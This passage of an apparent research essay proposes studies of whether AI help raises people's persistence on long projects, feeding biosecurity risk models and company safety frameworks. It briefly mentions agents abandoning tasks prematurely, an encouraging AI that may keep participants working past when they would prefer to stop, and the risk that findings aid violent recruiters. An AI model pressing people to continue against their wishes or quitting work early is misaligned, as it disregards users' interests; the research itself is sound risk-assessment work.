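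Zhao also found that asking for the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct midpoint, brought the error rate back down to that of a short task. So a person can get more reliable work by putting in more effort. The agent with a half-life of ten hours and a constant hazard would need 16 full attempts on average to complete a 40-hour job. If the person divides the job into four ten-hour pieces and checks each one, the agent needs about eight short attempts. The person has to check all of these attempts and be able to recognise a mistake, so delegation still requires some persistence and skill.

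Zhao's methods would also work on people. If each participant did two projects, researchers could see whether the same people quit early both times. That would help show whether the quitting hazard falls because people become more committed or because the least committed leave first. Researchers could also give some people a 20-hour version of a project and others a 60-hour version, then compare how many quit in the first ten hours. More early quitting in the longer version would show that the amount of work ahead puts people off.

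An agent test should also record how each run ends. Kwa and colleagues classified 8 of 31 sampled failures by a version of GPT-4, and 16 of 32 by o1, as "premature task abandonment". Those models are old, but the category matters for delegation because a person can tell an agent to continue if it stops too soon, whereas a hidden mistake may take hours to find.

Existing tests are too short for the newest models. In January 2026, METR (2026) wrote that relatively few tasks in its suite were still too hard for them. In March, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and said that the choice of tasks often created uncertainty of a factor of two in both directions. The 60-hour register project could therefore also serve as a test for agents working alone. If an agent reliably finished it without help, the user's persistence would hardly matter for that kind of work.

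### Objections to the design

Most volunteers care far less about a village's family trees than an attacker cares about an attack. Researchers can't recruit attackers, but they can vary how much volunteers want the result, for example by randomly offering them prizes of $50, $200 or $1,000. The willingness formula predicts that saving effort will make less difference to people who want the result more. If AI reduced quitting by 30% among people offered $50 and by 5% among those offered $1,000, it would be a mistake to apply the 30% figure to a fanatic. Testing this properly requires a large study, because detecting a difference between two effects typically takes about four times as many quits as detecting one effect of the same size.

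Transcribing registers also gives participants no moral reason to stop. The researchers could add a mild one by reducing a donation to charity whenever someone finishes, so that participants gain at other people's expense. This might show whether people mind less when an AI completes the last step. It would still reveal almost nothing about someone in Keith's position, looking at the people he had come to kill, and no acceptable experiment could. The design measures effort barriers and some motivational ones, and its results shouldn't be used to estimate how many people would overcome a reluctance to kill.

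The ethical problems are manageable. Participants may become bored or frustrated, and the encouraging AI may keep some of them working on a project they would be happier to leave. It would help to limit weekly hours and to remind participants at each session that they can stop and keep the fee. Hong's consent materials promised that participants who withdrew would still be paid for the time they had spent, so ethical practice already requires something close to this. The Los Alamos researchers recommend a formal ethics review even where the law doesn't require one. An evaluation can include planted failures without deceiving anyone if all participants are warned that some families are unusually difficult.

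The cost depends mainly on where people work. With 1,320 participants, the $300 fees would come to about $400,000, and prizes for a third of them would add almost $90,000. Staff, software and recruitment would be extra. A physical project costs much more per person, so the clock kits would probably have to go to a smaller sample that could detect only large effects. This limited sensitivity is a weakness because physical tedium is the kind AI does least to remove.

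Published results could show a recruiter for a violent group which kind of reassurance keeps people working, and a lone actor might use it on himself. The risk seems small, because advice on perseverance is already widely available and the experiment contains nothing about weapons. Researchers could still publish the size of each effect while withholding the exact instructions given to the most effective encouraging AI. Hong's trial offers a precedent, since an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the ethical risks of publication and authorised it.

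### Using the results in a risk estimate

The most useful result for a risk model is r, the ratio of the quitting hazards with and without AI. Volunteers' absolute quitting rate reflects the prize and the project, but the ratio has a better chance of applying elsewhere. If AI changes the hazard by the same factor throughout a project, the new perseverance rate is the old one raised to the power r:

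P_AI(t) = P(t)^r

If r is 0.7, the share still working after a year on Righetti's 1/t curve rises from 8% to 18%. At the survey's success rates for science graduates, this raises the share who succeed in the laboratory from about 1% to 1.8%, even though they have learned nothing from the AI.

The share who start would affect a different part of the model, the number of people who try. If AI raised that number by a quarter and r was 0.7, there would be about 2.2 times as many successes as without AI. This estimate is probably too high, because the extra people would tend to be less committed. Righetti's radicalization rate also includes the first month of work, so any effect AI has on quitting in that month should be counted in the number of attempts.

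Modellers should take the chance of success after a given number of hours from laboratory trials, and the number of hours people are willing to work from the persistence study, to avoid counting the same quitters twice. Since nobody knows how well the ratio r applies to attackers, a careful modeller would report results for both the measured value and r = 1, which means no effect on persistence.

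Company safety frameworks, the policies that link tests of a model to the safeguards it must have, appear not to require such measurements. Kwa and colleagues write that many leading developers have committed to basing their safeguards on measures of specific AI capabilities. A company can meet such a commitment by testing what its model knows and can do, without testing whether the model keeps people working. The planning trials by Anthropic and Reflection did not measure persistence either, a gap that Anthropic has acknowledged.

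Companies could begin with the discouraged-user test, because it is cheap enough to repeat for every model. The four-group study is too slow for that, but one company or a government institute could run it every year or two and share the results. A framework could then require stronger safeguards when the combined estimate of attempts, persistence and success exceeds a limit, even if none of the three would do so alone.
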